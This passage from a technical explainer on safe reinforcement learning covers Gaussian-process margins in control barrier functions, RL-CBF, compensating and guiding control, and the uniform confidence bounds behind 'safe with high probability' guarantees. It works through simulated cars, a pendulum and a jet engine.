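with L_f h and L_g h from the nominal model and G(x) a matrix square root of C(x), so that ‖G(x)v‖ is the standard deviation. The left side is linear in u. The right side is the length of a vector that is itself linear in v. Mathematicians call such an inequality a second-order cone constraint. With one action, the left side plotted against u is a straight line and the right side is a V with a rounded tip, and the filter may choose any action for which the line lies above the V. Those actions form an interval, and in higher dimensions a convex set. If the V is steep enough, no action qualifies.

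Finding the nearest permitted action is then a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly. Kumar and colleagues first write the problem as a nonconvex program with quadratic constraints, then prove that a change of variables makes it convex.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the cone program on a simulated cruise control. The car had a target speed of 24 metres per second and was following another travelling at 14, with a required headway of at least 1.8 seconds. Its true mass was 3,300 kilograms, twice the value in the nominal model, so braking slowed it half as much as predicted. When the filter used the nominal model, the car violated the headway limit after about seven seconds.

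That failed run supplied the first data. In each later episode, the car drove with the cone program until no action passed the test, and its new data then went into the GP. Castañeda and colleagues report that the program always ran out of passing actions before the car became unsafe. After seven episodes and 189 data points, the car completed the whole run within the limit and closely matched a controller that used the true dynamics. Each solve took 7.4 milliseconds on average on a laptop. The experiment had only two state variables and one action, and its first run broke the limit that the method is meant to enforce, which would be unacceptable for a car learning on a real road.

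### Learning drift and action effects for every state variable

Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, keep the full model and still obtain a cone program. They treat the dynamics as one unknown matrix F(x) = [f(x) g(x)], with one row for each of the n state variables, one column for the drift and one column for each action, so the state changes at the rate F(x)v. Fitting a separate GP to each entry would be incorrect, because each measurement mixes the drift with the effects of the actions. A single GP with an unrestricted covariance matrix between all entries captures the resulting correlations but takes a lot of computation.

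A matrix-variate GP restricts the covariance to a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. The matrix A describes how errors in the state variables are correlated, and B(x, x′) describes how errors in the drift and the action effects are correlated. For a drone with 12 state variables and 4 actions, A and B have 144 and 25 entries, while the unrestricted matrix has 3,600. With N measurements and n state variables, training requires inverting a matrix of size N instead of Nn, which reduces the leading term of the computation by a factor of 12³ = 1,728 for the drone. The covariance keeps its product form after each update, so the learner can keep adding measurements.

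Under this restriction, the covariances of the columns of F can differ only in scale, and the measurement noise must have a covariance proportional to A. In a pendulum simulation, Dhiman and colleagues found that the restricted model was much faster than the unrestricted one and about as accurate.

The variance of the barrier condition is the product of two terms:

(vᵀB(x, x)v) × (∇h(x)ᵀA∇h(x))

The safety margin depends on how well the data cover this action in this state and on how strongly the barrier function h reacts to errors in the state variables. It is scaled by a multiplier set by the required probability, which is about 1.64 for 95 per cent. For 50 per cent the multiplier is 0, which is equivalent to a filter that uses only the mean.

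Dhiman and colleagues also account for the time between computations. They tighten the condition further by a constant ζ, then calculate how long the controller can hold its action before the state could change enough to use up ζ. This calculation requires a limit on how fast the learned dynamics can vary. In a vehicle simulation, their analytical limit was a few orders of magnitude more cautious than a numerical estimate.

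Another complication arises when the action does not directly affect the rate of change of h. In the braking car, with h equal to the gap minus 10, the brakes affect the gap only by changing the speed. The barrier condition then needs the second derivative of h, which contains products of uncertain terms and so is no longer Gaussian. Dhiman and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance. This raises the multiplier on the standard deviation for 95 per cent confidence from 1.64 to 4.36.

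### Searching for the barrier function as well

All these methods need a valid h to begin with. Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, construct one from the learned model. They assume that g, the effect of the action, is known and fit one GP to each component of the drift f. They then use the largest standard deviation anywhere in the state space to set a single error box that applies at every state.

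The search is for a polynomial B, with the sign convention reversed so that B ≤ 0 means safe. B must be at most zero at all starting states and positive at all unsafe states. In every state, at least one action from a finite list must keep B from increasing, whatever error in the box occurs. This is the stricter kind of condition, which has no α term.

A solver first finds coefficients that satisfy these requirements at a finite sample of states. It then searches the whole state space for a state where they fail. If it finds one, it adds that state to the sample and tries again. If none exists, the coefficients define a barrier function for every model within the error box. The procedure can also run forever, or prove that no polynomial of the chosen form works.

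Jagtap and colleagues use the example of a jet engine model with two state variables, mass flow and pressure rise, and nine possible inputs. They fitted a GP to 35 noisy measurements, and its largest standard deviation was 0.036. They then chose an error box of ±0.05 and found a quadratic barrier function. They conclude from it that the engine avoids the unsafe states for all time with a probability of at least 0.9839.

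Jagtap and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling, with a million realisations, to estimate the probability that the model error stays in the box. They did not use the theoretical multiplier, which requires two quantities they describe as hard to compute. Sampling makes the figure usable but weakens its link to the theorem. The fitted kernel did recover some of the engine's structure. One component of the true drift does not depend on pressure, and its fitted length scale for pressure was about 6.5 million, in a state space 8 units wide.

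If the data are uneven, using a single box makes the margin larger than necessary in well-explored states, because the least explored region sets it everywhere. In return, the check covers all states before the engine runs, so the controller always has an action available as long as the error stays in the box. However, Jagtap and colleagues gathered their data by starting simulations from random states. An agent learning on a real engine has to start with data from the few states it can safely reach, so its box would be much larger.

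### Does the margin prevent violations?

Kumar and colleagues compared a GP with a margin against a neural network that corrects the barrier condition without a margin, as in the work of Taylor and colleagues. On a simulated Segway, they trained each method ten times, for five episodes each time, and tested it after each training from ten new starting points. The Segway left the safe set in 47 ± 30.6 per cent of the tests with the neural network and 24 ± 22.7 per cent with the GP. Most of the violations were small.

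The other system was a planar drone that had to fly around a circular obstacle. Its true mass was 1.8, compared with 1.5 in the nominal model. After ten episodes of training, the drone violated the limit in 38.8 ± 21.3 per cent of the tests with the neural network and 11.1 ± 11.9 per cent with the GP. These figures cover nine of the ten training runs, because training diverged in the tenth for both methods.

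If the ± values are standard deviations across training runs, the difference between the two methods is about 1.9 standard errors on the Segway and about 3.4 on the drone, so the drone result is fairly convincing and the Segway result less so. Neither result isolates the effect of the margin, because the methods also use different types of model, and a GP may simply predict better than a neural network after five episodes. Kumar and colleagues show a GP without the margin only in individual trajectories. In one that started near the edge of the training region, the Segway slightly left the safe set with the neural network and with the GP without a margin, but stayed inside when the GP had a margin.

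Kumar and colleagues also used a small margin. They started with a multiplier of 1, which corresponds to about 84 per cent confidence in a single prediction. When no action passed the test, they lowered the multiplier for the rest of the episode. This kept the filter running but reduced the margin when the GP was most uncertain. A violation rate of 24 per cent is therefore consistent with the theory, which guarantees little at such settings.

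### The cost of more data

The GP formulas require inverting an N × N matrix, which takes a number of operations proportional to N³. This is manageable for the 189 points in the cruise control example, but a robot that records its state 50 times per second collects 1,000 points in 20 seconds and 180,000 in an hour. Inverting the matrix for 180,000 points takes almost six million times as long as for 1,000, and the matrix alone fills about 260 gigabytes at standard precision.

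Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by training on only the latest batch of about 1,000 points. The GP then loses the data from states that the agent has not visited recently, and its standard deviation there rises again. This is cautious, but the agent has to gather the same information again. They also mention local GPs, which split the data among several small models, and sparse GPs, which summarise the data with a smaller number of representative points. With M such points, the number of operations in the main computation scales as about NM² instead of N³, so 200 points would make the hour of robot data manageable.

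A sparse GP used in a safety filter must closely approximate both the mean and the standard deviation of the full GP. If its standard deviation is too small, the filter permits actions that the full GP would have ruled out, and the confidence level attached to k no longer applies. An engineer can test for this by comparing the two GPs on a subset of the data small enough for the exact formulas.

Researchers are still working on faster GP methods. *Gaussian Process Implicit Surfaces as Control Barrier Functions for Safe Robot Navigation* (2025) uses a sparse GP with pseudo-inputs, representative points that need not coincide with any measurement. Its GP models the barrier function rather than the dynamics, so it handles uncertainty about where the unsafe states are. *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025) addresses the online case, in which the model must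 update fast enough for the controller. When data arrive one point at a time, a learner can also update the existing matrix factorisation instead of recomputing it. Each update then takes on the order of N² operations, which only delays the slowdown because N, the number of data points, keeps growing as the agent trains.

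## How does a compensating controller keep a model-free learner safe?

Model-free RL algorithms learn a policy from rewards without a model of the system, so they cannot check whether an action is safe before taking it. RL-CBF (Cheng et al., 2019) adds a separate, model-based controller that works with any such algorithm. The policy proposes an action, the controller adds the smallest correction that makes the action satisfy the tightened barrier condition, and the system receives the sum.

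### The smallest correction

Let u_RL be the proposed action and a the correction. At each time step the controller solves this program:

minimise ‖a‖ + Kε over a and ε ≥ 0, subject to

pᵀf(x) + pᵀg(x)(u_RL + a) + pᵀμ(x) − k|p|ᵀσ(x) + q ≥ (1 − η)h(x) − ε

u_min ≤ u_RL + a ≤ u_max

The first constraint applies the barrier condition, with its Gaussian-process margin, to the corrected action. The second keeps that action within the limits of the motors or brakes. The two can conflict, so the slack variable ε lets the program violate the barrier condition, with a penalty of K per unit of ε. Cheng and colleagues suggest a K of around 10¹².

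For the car with a single measurement, the tightened speed limit was 21.5 metres per second at a gap of 30 metres. If the learner proposes 27, the controller adds a correction of −5.5, and ε is zero. At a gap of 12 metres, the limit was 16.4. If the brakes cannot bring the car below 18 metres per second in time, the program returns 18 and ε is 1.6.

In this example, each metre per second of correction adds 1 to the objective and reduces the penalty by K. With K below 1, the optimal solution would be to make no correction. With any K above 1, the program corrects as far as the brakes allow before it uses slack. This is why the exact value of K hardly matters as long as it is large.

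The slack ε measures only the violations that the model predicts. On the unmodelled slope, ε would be zero at every step even while the car kept violating the true barrier condition. Kushwaha and Biron warn that slack may hide modelling errors in this way, and that engineers have no principled method for choosing the penalty on slack.

### From compensating to guiding

In the simplest version of the method, which Cheng and colleagues call compensating control, the learner updates its policy based on the actions it proposed, even though the system executed different ones. Suppose the policy proposes speeds around 27 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1, and the filter lowers any speed above 21.5 to 21.5. All the lowered proposals then earn the same reward. The learner would have to propose a speed below 21.5 to find out whether slower driving is better, and the chance of that is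 about one in 50 million.

Guiding control makes past corrections part of the controller that the learner improves. After i policy updates, the deployed action is

uᵢ(x) = u_RL,ᵢ(x) + a₀(x) + a₁(x) + … + aᵢ₋₁(x) + aᵢ(x)

where aⱼ is the correction that the program computed for the controller of iteration j. In the example, the first correction of −5.5 moves the centre of the next proposals to 21.5, so about half of them now fall below the limit and earn different rewards. If an update then raises the centre to 22.5, the filter subtracts another 1 and the running total becomes −6.5.

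Computing the sum of the earlier corrections, a₀ + … + aᵢ₋₁, exactly would be slow because each correction depends on an earlier policy. After 100 updates, the controller would have to store 100 earlier policy networks and solve 100 earlier programs in sequence. Cheng and colleagues instead train one small feedforward network on the totals recorded during the previous iteration and use its output in place of the exact sum.

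An error in this network does not weaken the filter, because the program runs last and checks the whole action. If the network outputs −3 where the true total is −5.5, the program adds the missing −2.5. Some newer methods give up this protection for speed. Because the optimisation takes a lot of computation for systems with many actions, *FAITH* (2026) trains a feedforward network to replace it. The executed action then satisfies the learned safety constraint only to within the network's error.

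### Two guarantees for two controllers

The theorem behind RL-CBF covers both safety and reward. If the program has a solution with slack ε = 0 at every state in the safe set, the set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ. If some states need slack, but no state in the larger set h ≥ −ε_max/η needs more than ε_max, that larger set is forward invariant instead, by the same algebra as for a one-step prediction error.

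The safety proof relies on the fact that an action that passes the tightened test also passes the real one, as long as the Gaussian process's intervals hold. However, the proof treats 1 − δ, the confidence level of the interval, as the probability of staying safe for all time, which is a much stronger claim.

The reward part applies when the learner uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. With J for the expected discounted reward, the bound is

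J(uᵢ − aᵢ) ≥ J(uᵢ₋₁) − 2λγD / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets the weight of later rewards, and D is the limit on the policy change. The constant λ is the largest expected gain or loss, in any state, from taking one action with the new controller instead of the old one. At γ = 0.99 the factor in front of λD is 19,800, so the bound allows a large loss of reward unless the updates are tiny.

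The controller on the left, uᵢ − aᵢ, lacks the latest correction, so the system never runs it. The safety part of the theorem is about uᵢ, the controller that is deployed. Cheng and colleagues argue that this difference does not matter because the latest correction soon falls to zero as the learner begins to propose safe actions by itself. They acknowledge that the reward bound may fail once the small network replaces the exact sum.

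The proof also treats the corrections as a fixed shift of the policy's distribution in each state, because shifting two distributions by the same amount does not change the distance between them. This is at best an approximation, since the correction depends on the sampled action as well as the state. For example, the filter lowers a proposed action of 27 by 5.5, lowers 23 by 1.5 and leaves 20 unchanged.

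### The pendulum and the five cars

Cheng and colleagues tested RL-CBF in two simulations with two learning algorithms, TRPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), running each with and without the filter. DDPG trains a critic, a network that estimates the long-term reward of an action in a given state, and adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

The first task was to balance a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, using torques between −15 and 15. The nominal model had a mass and length of 1.4, while the true values were both 1. In the plots of the largest angle in each episode, neither filtered learner left the safe range, whereas TRPO and DDPG alone violated it severely. Both filtered learners also approached the best reward much faster than the unfiltered ones.

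In a representative trial, the first policy was poor, and the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the safe range because it corrected only as much as safety required. Under the last policy, the pendulum moved quickly to the upright position and the filter made no corrections.

In the second task, five cars drove in a line and the agent controlled the acceleration of the fourth. The reward favoured low fuel use and penalised gaps under 3 metres, and the filter enforced a hard minimum of 2 metres. The nominal model ignored drag and used wrong values for how the other drivers respond, such as a braking strength of 18 when the true value was 20. All accelerations contained random noise.

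Cheng and colleagues report no violations with the filter, while TRPO and DDPG alone had collisions in almost all trials, even late in training. TRPO learned faster with the filter and reached a higher reward. DDPG never found a good policy, with or without the filter, but the filtered version still kept a safe distance, which is evidence that the filter protects the system even when learning fails.

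The experiments include no filter without the Gaussian process and no compensating version without guidance, so it is unclear which component made learning faster. The improvement could come from the guidance or from keeping the agent out of states where it would crash. The car could also accelerate and brake at up to 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration due to gravity. Real brakes achieve less than a tenth of that, so the test provides little evidence about a car that is physically unable to stop in time.

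### What the guarantee assumes

The algorithm first fits the Gaussian process after the first episode ends, so during that episode the program can use only the nominal model and the prior standard deviation s, which an engineer chose before seeing any data. With s = 2 metres and k = 2, the following car starts with a margin of 4 metres, which covers the 2-metre error on the slope. With s = 0.5 metres, the margin would be 1 metre, and a filtered action at the limit would break the true condition from the first second. Safety at the start of learning therefore depends on the engineer's estimate of the nominal model's error. Throughout training, the Gaussian process updates only between episodes, so an unexpected observation during one episode does not change the margin until the next.

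RL-CBF also assumes that the residual depends on the state alone. The drag on the controlled car fits this assumption, but the pendulum's residual also depends on torque. Torque enters the pendulum's equations with the coefficient 3/(ml²), where m is the mass and l the length. The paper does not calculate this coefficient, but its parameters give a true value of 3 and a nominal value of 3/1.4³, or about 1.09. Each unit of torque therefore accelerates the pendulum 2.7 times as much as the model predicts. At full torque, this makes the predicted acceleration wrong by about 29 radians per second squared, while the model's error about gravity adds at most 3.5 within the safe range.

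Most of the error can therefore come from the action. As with the car's throttle, the Gaussian process can learn only an average error for each state, and that average becomes out of date when the next policy update changes the torques.

The pendulum may have stayed safe because the error often helps. When the pendulum swings towards the edge, the filter has to command an inward torque, and the real torque is stronger than predicted. The error is dangerous where the filter still permits an outward torque, since that torque is also 2.7 times too strong.

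In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name RL-CBF among the methods whose state-only residual can bias the model and invalidate the safety guarantee. Their own residual has a part that is linear in the action. They build it from a fixed set of random sine and cosine functions, whose weights they fit by regression. The margin is a high quantile of the model's past errors in predicting the barrier condition, and the method continually adjusts the quantile during the run. The margin is the same for all states and actions, so unlike σ(x) it does not widen when the robot enters unfamiliar states.

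Zhou and colleagues trained on a simulated cart with a balancing pole and a simulated quadrotor, 100 times each, and counted a run as safe only if h stayed positive through all training episodes. With the margin, 100 per cent of the cart runs and 98 per cent of the quadrotor runs were safe. With the same model but no margin, 19 per cent of the cart runs and none of the quadrotor runs were safe, although the average violation was small. This comparison isolates the effect of the margin, unlike Kumar and colleagues' comparison of a Gaussian process with a neural network. Zhou and colleagues report no safety rate for a state-only residual with the same margin, so their results do not show how much the action-dependent residual adds to safety.

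Cheng and colleagues' theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, but their second experiment, a car simulation, adds noise to every acceleration. The Gaussian process's variance formula omits this noise, so the theorem does not strictly cover that experiment.

Finally, Cheng and colleagues assume they have a valid safe set, which they call a significant assumption. A limit on the pendulum's angle alone would not give a valid safe set, just as a limit on the gap alone did not for the braking car. A pendulum at 0.9 radians, moving outward at 3 radians per second, would leave the safe range because even full torque needs about 0.14 radians to stop it.

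Learning the barrier function does not remove this problem. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the probability that a system with a learned barrier function h leaves the physical safe set. The bound holds only if the learned set lies inside the physical safe set and the episode starts in the learned set. A controller can check the starting state by evaluating h there, but this does not show that the whole learned set is safe.

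*V-OCBF* (2025), a method that learns barrier functions from recorded data, compares errors in the filter's model with errors in the barrier function. With a barrier learned directly from the data, the safety score was 99.52 per cent when the filter used the true dynamics and 98.28 per cent when it used learned ones. The score fell to 94.64 per cent when the barrier was also trained with the learned dynamics. The paper describes the first drop as small, though the shortfall from 100 per cent rose from 0.48 to 1.72 points. The larger second drop suggests that a model accurate enough for filtering actions can still be too inaccurate for determining which states are safe.

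### A safety layer inside the policy

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) criticize three other features of RL-CBF: an affine h can describe only obstacles with flat sides, a poor approximation of past corrections can mislead the learner, and the learner's loss functions ignore how the filter changes its actions.

Their filter uses the continuous-time barrier condition, which stays linear in the action even when h is curved. For a round obstacle of radius r, h can therefore be the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus r². The margin is the same as in RL-CBF, except that the gradient of h replaces the fixed vector p.

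Because the objective ‖a‖² + lε² squares the slack ε, the optimal solution always leaves some violation when a correction is needed, even if a fully compliant action exists. For example, if the condition requires a correction of 5.5 and l is 1,000, the optimal solution corrects by about 5.4945 and leaves a violation of 0.0055. A larger l makes the violation negligible.

Emam and colleagues mainly change how the policy is trained. They use soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy with the help of a critic and rewards randomness in the policy's actions. They train the critic on the corrected action, since that action produced the reward. They then treat the quadratic program as the policy's last layer and calculate how its output changes with its input, so the learner can adjust its proposed actions based on their effect after correction.

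For one barrier condition, the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposal has a simple form. If the proposal passes, it is the identity matrix I. If the filter intervenes, it is

I − nnᵀ/‖n‖²

where n is the vector L_g h, written as a column. This matrix removes the component of a change that points across the boundary of the permitted actions and preserves the component that runs along it. If the barrier condition restricts a car's speed but not its steering, the learner still receives information about steering, but none about speed.

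Emam and colleagues compared their method with two baselines: SAC with an ordinary safety filter, and the same setup with the correction network from RL-CBF added. Both baselines used the new robust barrier condition, so the experiments compare training methods more than safety methods. None of the methods violated a constraint. The disturbances in the dynamics to be learned were all functions of the state, or nearly so, which suits a residual that depends only on the state.

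A wheeled robot steering around circular obstacles learned only slightly faster with the differentiable layer than with the baselines. In a five-car task like that of Cheng and colleagues, the layer helped much more, and the baseline without the correction network failed to learn a meaningful policy in several of its ten runs. Emam and colleagues attribute the difference to the filter, which can abruptly brake or accelerate the car in traffic. For a learner that ignores the filter, this amounts to a sudden change in the dynamics.

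The derivative itself is unlikely to explain the gain. The controlled car has only one action, so the matrix above is zero whenever the filter intervenes, and almost zero with slack. The gain probably comes from training the critic on the actions the car actually took. In both tasks, the agent learned even faster when it also trained on short simulated trajectories from the partly learned model.

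A policy trained with a filter can also overfit to the constraints it trained under. Emam and colleagues tested the trained robot on 200 new obstacle layouts without further learning. It reached the goal in 17 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for the baseline, because its critic still gave low values to places where the old obstacles had been. A modified loss that ignores future corrections when estimating later rewards raised the success rate to 63 per cent. Training without obstacles or a filter gave 81 per cent. For a simulated planar quadcopter, the figures in the same order were 52, 34, 69 and 87 per cent.

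### Learning around the filter and learning through it

A learning algorithm can treat the safety filter as part of the environment, as in compensating control, or as part of the policy, with gradients passing through it. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that the best achievable reward is the same in both cases. For a family of algorithms that use stochastic policies and estimate the value of states rather than actions, the individual parameter updates are also identical.

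The two approaches differ for deterministic policies such as those of DDPG because the filter maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action, an effect Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. At a gap of 30 metres, proposals of 23, 27 and 40 metres per second all become 21.5. If the best speed is 20, the learner should lower its proposal, but it gets the same reward for proposing 23 as for proposing 40.

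When an agent learns around the filter, its critic rates proposals. A perfect critic would be flat above 21.5 and give the policy no direction in which to improve, but an imperfect one smooths the corner at 21.5 and may leave a useful slope by accident. When an agent learns through the filter, its critic rates only safe actions and can correctly slope towards 20. However, the filter's derivative is zero for proposals above 21.5, so none of that slope reaches the policy, however good the critic is. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, aliasing harmed learning through the filter more than learning around it.

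The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the square of the correction. With a weight of 0.1, a proposal of 27 is penalised by about 3.0 and a proposal of 23 by about 0.2, which encourages the learner to move towards the permitted speeds. For learning through the filter, Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate critic that estimates future penalties. With suitable remedies, learning through the filter matched or outperformed learning around it across a range of tasks.

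The experiments used safe sets computed in advance, and a learned model complicates the remedy. At a gap of 12 metres, where the car has no data, the filter lowers a proposal of 19 metres per second to 16.4. The proposal incurs about 0.7 in penalties even if the nominal limit of 20.4 is correct. The learner is then penalized for the model's uncertainty, which gives it an incentive to avoid states where data are scarce.

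A wrong model can also make the gradient wrong, since the direction n comes from the modelled effect of the action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that a mismatch between model and system can make the filter correct actions in an inconsistent direction. It proposes a network that estimates the safety value of each state and action from observed transitions. The filter takes its direction from this network's gradient instead of differentiating the dynamics model, so it depends on that gradient being accurate.

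Whether filtering reduces long-run reward depends on how much the filter forbids. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with a filter eventually performs as well as one optimised directly under the same hard constraints. The result assumes an idealised filter that blocks every unsafe action and restricts the agent no more than necessary. A filter with a Gaussian-process margin does not meet this assumption as long as it forbids safe actions, such as speeds between 16.4 and 20.4 metres per second at a gap of 12 metres when the nominal model is right.

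## What does "safe with high probability" promise?

A filter with a Gaussian-process (GP) margin can fail when the true residual lies outside the interval the margin covers. RL-CBF uses two standard deviations, which gives about 95 per cent confidence in a single prediction. But the filter relies on a new prediction at every time step, and a guarantee for a whole trajectory requires the true residual to lie within the interval at every step.

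### From one interval to a whole trajectory

A pointwise interval contains the true residual with a stated probability for one state, action and data set, all chosen beforehand. A uniform bound holds with a stated probability for all states, actions and data sizes at once.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each 95 per cent interval fails independently of the others. The chance that all 100 intervals hold is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Only optimistic errors endanger the car, but the chance of having none in 100 steps is still only about 8 per cent.

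The union bound gives a simple fix. The chance that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, so 100 intervals all hold with at least 95 per cent probability if each fails with probability at most 0.0005. That takes a multiplier of about 3.5 instead of 2. For 10,000 steps the multiplier is about 4.6, so it grows slowly with the length of the run.

Neither calculation describes a real run exactly, because the errors are correlated. If the car holds a gap of 30 metres for 100 seconds between two updates of the GP, the filter uses the same prediction 100 times. The interval then contains the true residual at all 100 steps or at none, and the chance of covering them all is 95 per cent. With a length scale of 5 metres, the residuals at gaps of 30 and 29 metres have a correlation of 0.98 before the GP is fitted to any data, so 100 steps within a few metres of each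 other are closer to one test than to 100 independent tests.

If the errors are Gaussian and the 100 states are chosen in advance, correlation between the errors can only raise the chance that all the intervals hold, so that chance is between 0.6 and 95 per cent. In RL, though, the policy determines which states are visited and exploits the model's optimistic errors, so the intervals can fail more often than their confidence level implies.

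A bound that covers every state the agent might visit avoids this problem. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, apply the union bound to every state on a finite grid and to every data size. Their multiplier at step t is

√(2 ln(π²t²|D| / (6δ)))

where |D| is the number of grid states and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 1,000 states and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 4.6 at the first step and 6.3 at the hundredth. This result requires the true residual to be a random draw from the GP that the engineer specified. The 95 per cent is then an average over all the systems that this GP describes, whereas the engineer has one particular car.

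### The uniform bound for a learned barrier condition

Castañeda and colleagues avoid the assumption of a random residual in their work on cruise control. They treat the error Δ(x, u) in the nominal rate of change of h as a fixed, unknown function and take a bound from Srinivas and colleagues. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

|μ(x, u) − Δ(x, u)| ≤ βσ(x, u) for all x, u and N

β = (2η² + 300κ ln³((N + 1)/δ))^½

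Here N is the number of data points, and η is an upper bound on the norm of Δ, which measures how large and how irregular the function is. The maximum information gain, κ, is the most that N + 1 measurements could reveal about Δ. Earlier, η stood for the rate in the barrier condition and κ for the kernel.

The probability is only over the noise in the training data. A δ of 0.05 therefore allows the bound to fail somewhere in up to 5 per cent of training runs. If a manufacturer copied one trained model into 1,000 cars, the bound would be valid in all of them or in none.

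Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, use this bound to prove that the safe set is forward invariant with probability at least 1 − δ, under conditions that keep a permitted action available. They note that the proof works because the bound covers all deviations jointly, unlike the pointwise intervals of RL-CBF.

The price is the size of β. After its seven episodes, the simulated car had N = 189 data points, and the confidence level was 95 per cent. Even with η = 0 and κ = 1,

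β ≥ (300 × ln³(190/0.05))^½ = (300 × 560)^½ ≈ 410

Setting κ to 1 is generous because it understates the information gain, which Srinivas and colleagues give as ½ ln det(I + K/σₙ²) for a set of measurements with kernel matrix K. In the example of the car on the slope, a single measurement already gives ½ ln(1 + 4/0.09) = 1.9.

That car has only one data point, so its β is lower, but still at least 123. At a gap of 30 metres, where the standard deviation is 0.30 metres, the margin would be 36 metres and the speed limit would be −14 metres per second, so the filter would approve the next second only if the car reversed at about 50 kilometres per hour.

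The margin shrinks slowly as data are added. After 900 measurements at a gap of 30 metres, the standard deviation at that gap falls to 0.01 metres, but β has grown to at least 530, so the margin is still more than 5 metres.

### The multipliers that engineers use

Castañeda and colleagues give the confidence level for their simulation but not the value of β, so readers can't tell whether the simulated car used the theorem's multiplier. Kumar and colleagues started with β = 1. Jagtap and colleagues state the same formula as Castañeda and colleagues, but their error box of ±0.05 for the jet engine is only 1.4 times the largest standard deviation. With their 35 data points and stated probability, the formula would give a box of at least ±15, far more than control inputs between −2 and 2 could counteract.

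Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found the same gap in a related field in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system by trying only settings whose predicted performance, minus a GP margin, stays above a safety threshold. Its theory relies on the same kind of uniform bound, but its implementations use constant multipliers such as 2, 3 or 4 instead. Fiedler and colleagues point out that this invalidates the guarantee.

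They then measured how often a multiplier of 2 fails. They generated 100 random functions, drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points from each, and checked whether the interval contained the whole function. On average, it failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. A spread that large means the failures were concentrated in some of the functions, as one would expect of correlated errors. New measurements of the same kind would have helped little for those functions.

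Two features of the test made it hard for the multiplier. The data came from the interval between 0 and 1, while the check ran from −2 to 2, so most of the failures may lie outside that interval, though an exploring agent eventually has to leave the region its data covers. All the functions also had a norm of 10, which allows values up to ten prior standard deviations from zero, while using a multiplier of 2 assumes that the function is typical under the GP prior.

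### Tighter bounds

Much of the 410 comes from the constant 300 and the cubed logarithm. Srinivas and colleagues say they did not optimise the constants. They wanted to prove how fast an algorithm finds the maximum of an unknown function, and the growth rate matters more for that than the constants do.

According to Fiedler and colleagues, most analyses of SafeOpt now use a bound that Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2017:

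β = η + R√(2(κ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R limits the tails of the noise and equals the standard deviation if the noise is Gaussian. In units where R is 1, the second term is about 3.2 for κ = 1 and δ = 0.05. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) describes the improvement in the speed of optimisation as only logarithmic. For a safety margin, the same improvement reduces an unusable value of 410 to one that a filter can use.

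The maximum information gain remains awkward, because it refers to the most informative measurements anyone could have taken. For the squared-exponential kernel, Srinivas and colleagues bound its growth by (ln N)^(d+1), where d is the number of inputs. For a drone with 12 state variables, the exponent is 13. Fiedler and colleagues use a version, which they trace to a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, that replaces this worst case with the information gain g of the data actually collected:

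β = η + (R/σₙ)√(2(g + ln(1/δ)))

They report that bounds of this type are often not much wider than the usual constants. For the car with its single measurement, g is 1.9 and the second term is 3.1, if R equals the assumed noise level σₙ. The rest depends on the norm bound η:

| Norm bound η | Multiplier | Speed limit at a 30 m gap (m/s) | Speed limit at a 12 m gap (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (constant multiplier) | 2.0 | 21.5 | 16.4 |
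| 2 | 5.1 | 20.5 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 18.1 | −5.9 |

The car now loses at most a few metres per second of speed near states covered by its data. It has no data in the slipstream, so the choice of η determines whether it may drive there.

### Where would the norm bound come from?

Each kernel κ defines a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The space contains all weighted sums Σ aᵢκ(x, xᵢ) of kernel functions centred on different states, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is ΣΣ aᵢaⱼκ(xᵢ, xⱼ). The norm is larger when the function takes large values or changes over distances shorter than the length scale.

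Engineers have no established way to turn what they know about a machine into this number. They may know that a slope adds at most 3 metres per second, or that drag grows with the square of speed, but they can't get a norm from either fact. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that a reliable bound cannot currently be derived from established engineering knowledge.

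Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with the data-dependent bound and a permitted failure rate of 1 per cent. When they guessed η to be 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 runs tried an unsafe setting, about 13 times the permitted number, although every other part of the formula was right. With a constant multiplier of 2, the number of unsafe runs was 2,862.

When the norm is unknown, Srinivas and colleagues suggest guessing a value and doubling it if it proves too low. This works for an algorithm that optimizes reward, because a bad guess only reduces the reward. But with a safety filter, the first sign that the guess was too low might be a crash. Starting from a huge value doesn't help either, because the margin then forbids nearly everything, as the last row of the table shows.

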